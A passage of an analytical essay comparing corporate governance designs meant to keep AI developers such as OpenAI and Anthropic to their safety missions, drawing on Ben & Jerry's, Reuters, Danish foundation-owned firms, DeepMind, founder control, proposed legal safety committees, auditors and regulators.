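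OpenAI's committee also has power over only one subject, but it is better protected because the Foundation behind it appoints the company's directors. Ben & Jerry's board could not appoint Unilever's directors.

### Ice cream and catastrophe

Ben & Jerry's directors took a side in a conflict that bitterly divided their customers. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that this fell outside the mission in the 2000 agreement, which covered matters such as sustainability, charity and growth hormones in milk. The company's articles called that mission "nonpartisan". If they are right, the directors got into trouble by departing from their mission. An AI safety committee that delays a model because of its test results, by contrast, is carrying out its mission.

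A temporary success is also worth more to an AI company's safety mission than it was to Ben & Jerry's mission. Ben & Jerry's directors announced an end to sales, but the sales never stopped, so the directors gained little. If a safety committee holds back a dangerous model for three months before investors overrule it, the public is safer during those months, and the company may use the time to fix the problem. However, the investors might then dismiss the committee, leaving nobody to stop the next model.

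The sample is also tiny, since OpenAI is the only other company that Fried and Reiter count as having fully insulated guardians. Even if only half of such arrangements ever failed, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time.

Their count also depends on how much conflict between mission and profit a company must face to be included. When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a group of trustees a special share that could outvote all the others to protect its independence. They have held it for four decades without a major public dispute with investors. But when the Thomson family's company wanted to buy Reuters, the trustees waived their rule that nobody could own more than 15%, and the family took control in 2008. The trustees may have been right that the family would respect the newsroom, but they gave up a central protection when a buyer wanted them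 to.

### OpenAI in 2023 as a second failure

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, apparently at least partly over safety. This nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, but the directors failed to keep him out, and most of them lost their seats. Fried and Reiter describe Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as among the most safety-minded researchers. Both eventually left to start rival companies.

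This was arguably a defeat for the directors, but it is harder to show that it made OpenAI less safe. Sutskever and Murati had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left anyway. OpenAI has since gained its safety committee and the mission-only rule for safety decisions. Nobody knows how careful the company would have been if the old board had stayed. Fried and Reiter write only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

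They also doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused such a crisis. That is probably right, but those directors would also be slower to dismiss a chief executive whose company was profitable but who really was hiding safety problems.

The scholars do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, and they know that if they abandon a project, engineers can take it elsewhere. But guardians change over the decades, as they did at Ben & Jerry's, and nobody can predict what their successors will care about.

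### Letting investors dismiss the guardians

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because investors can override the trustees. They expect the threat of an override to keep trustees from acting unreasonably, so that investors rarely need to use it. They argue that investors would probably not use the override when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public anger or government intervention. They concede that the override also makes trustees more likely to do too little.

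The argument works well if everyone can see whether the danger is real. Investors will accept a delay if test results frighten them. They can also remove trustees who stop a harmless product because of a private obsession, and the public loses nothing.

This arrangement works much less well when trustees see a danger that investors doubt. Suppose the trustees think a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while investors put the chance at 0.1% based on the same tests. A long delay would cost the investors $100 billion, and they could sincerely consider the trustees unreasonable and dismiss them. Even if the trustees' estimate were correct, there would be a 95% chance that releasing the model caused no catastrophe, and the investors would then seem to have been right.

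Trustees who expect to be dismissed may also back down before anyone votes. Fried told Gioino that he expects this if investors really dislike a plan, and he regards it as a benefit. For a safety decision it could be the worst outcome, because the model would go on sale without the public ever learning that the trustees had objected. Fried acknowledged that the arrangement has not yet been tested.

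### What the founders' share changes

Fried and Reiter finished their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the founders' controlling share, Class F. At the time, each of the seven founders appeared to own slightly less than 2% of the company. Fried and Reiter expected new share sales to reduce both those stakes and the founders' ability to block the override.

The founders have instead become much harder to outvote. If Class F shares count toward the override, the founders effectively control it. If those shares don't count, outside investors might still be able to remove the Trust on their own.

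Investors have also lost two protections that the paper describes: the 61% rule for certain board decisions and the preferred investors' seat on the board.

This weakens the claim that Anthropic is safer for investors because they can dismiss its guardians, but it doesn't mean the trustees can do as they like. The founders have large fortunes at stake, so they might use their votes, perhaps with the employees' help, to check the trustees as Fried and Reiter wanted investors to do. But the founders also run the company, so if the trustees ever need to restrain its managers, those same managers may have the votes to remove the Trust.

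### Companies that belong to foundations

Northern Europe has many more companies controlled by people whom investors do not choose. In Denmark, foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Outside investors own most of the shares in both, but the foundations hold most of the votes.

Research on foundation-owned companies is fairly encouraging. Early work found them about as efficient as ordinary companies, even though the people in charge of the foundations had no money at stake. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen later studied just over a hundred of these companies in Denmark and found that they performed better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. OpenAI's arrangement is close to the opposite, since most of its Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

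Foundation-owned companies also seem to last longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite a Danish estimate that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Some of that gap probably exists because founders tend to leave foundations businesses that are already healthy and stable.

The larger problem with the comparison is that these foundations usually want what investors want. Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research out of the company's profits. Fried and Reiter make the same point about the Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate company and uses the income to run a school. Because dividends fund its mission, a foundation can own a profitable company for a century without having to choose between the two.

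When Novo Nordisk's foundation did intervene in late 2025, it was trying to make the company more competitive. It forced out the chair and six other directors because it thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for obesity drugs. This shows that a foundation can act decisively against a board. The OpenAI Foundation also gains when its company does, but its mission may require it to give up some of that gain. Fried and Reiter expect this financial interest to make the foundation's directors somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit.

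### DeepMind asks for independence

The London AI laboratory DeepMind tried to gain legal autonomy after Google bought it in 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board but did not disclose who sat on it. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

DeepMind's talks with Google about gaining more independence failed. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had told its staff the talks were over. Google owned the whole company and had paid for years of heavy losses, so it had little reason to give up control. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

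Ben & Jerry's got its independent board because it asked before the sale, when other buyers were interested. DeepMind's founders asked after they had sold, when they had little to offer Google except their willingness to stay. Independence might not have made DeepMind safer, because the company would still have needed someone to pay for its computers. But as part of Google, it has no outside guardian who can stop a release.

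### Control by a founder

A founder with a majority of the votes can resist investors without any guardian. Mark Zuckerberg has such a majority at Meta. In 2022, Meta's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion and the company's share price fell by almost two-thirds, but investors could not make him change course. A founder who cared as much about safety as Zuckerberg did about virtual reality could pay for a very long delay.

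Founder control avoids several weaknesses of part-time guardians. The founder already runs the company, knows what the staff know and can order them to stop. Founder control also avoids the need for approval from a trust or its directors, which Fried told Gioino can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

The drawback of founder control is that nobody can overrule a founder who is reckless or simply wrong. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg cannot be removed without his consent. Guardians can at least replace a chief executive who has become too focused on winning.

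### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety, modeled on the audit committees that listed companies already need. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in the field, who would recommend rules for the company, require regular audits and set up a system for holding managers to the rules.

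The proposal would bring in the AI researchers that Anthropic's safety committee lacks. It would also apply to careless startups, which are unlikely to appoint guardians voluntarily.

But the proposal gives the committee no clear power to stop a release, and investors could still elect and replace its members. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could list possible candidates on its website, so the investors' trade group would keep the list of people meant to restrain them. A rule for startups leaves out Google and Meta. A company could also avoid the law by incorporating in another state, unless every state passed the same one.

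### Auditors and regulators

Outside auditors don't need a board seat or shares to check whether a company is keeping its promises. They address one of the main problems with guardians, who often know only what the company tells them. But auditors usually cannot stop the company from acting, and the company usually pays them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. A law can require audits, as Illinois has done for AI developers, but it still matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

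Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do little good if less careful rivals rush to take the business those companies give up. No guardian can solve this problem alone, but a regulator can, because it can order every developer to wait. A regulator also does not depend on the company for its income.

Regulators have weaknesses too. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit have the will, resources or political strength to enforce its mission. An official may also intervene for the wrong reason. In 2002 the Hershey Trust planned to sell its controlling stake in Hershey, which would have made the investments of the school it funds safer. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. The legal scholars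 Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that news of the planned sale had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25%, and that the sale's cancellation lowered it by almost 12%.
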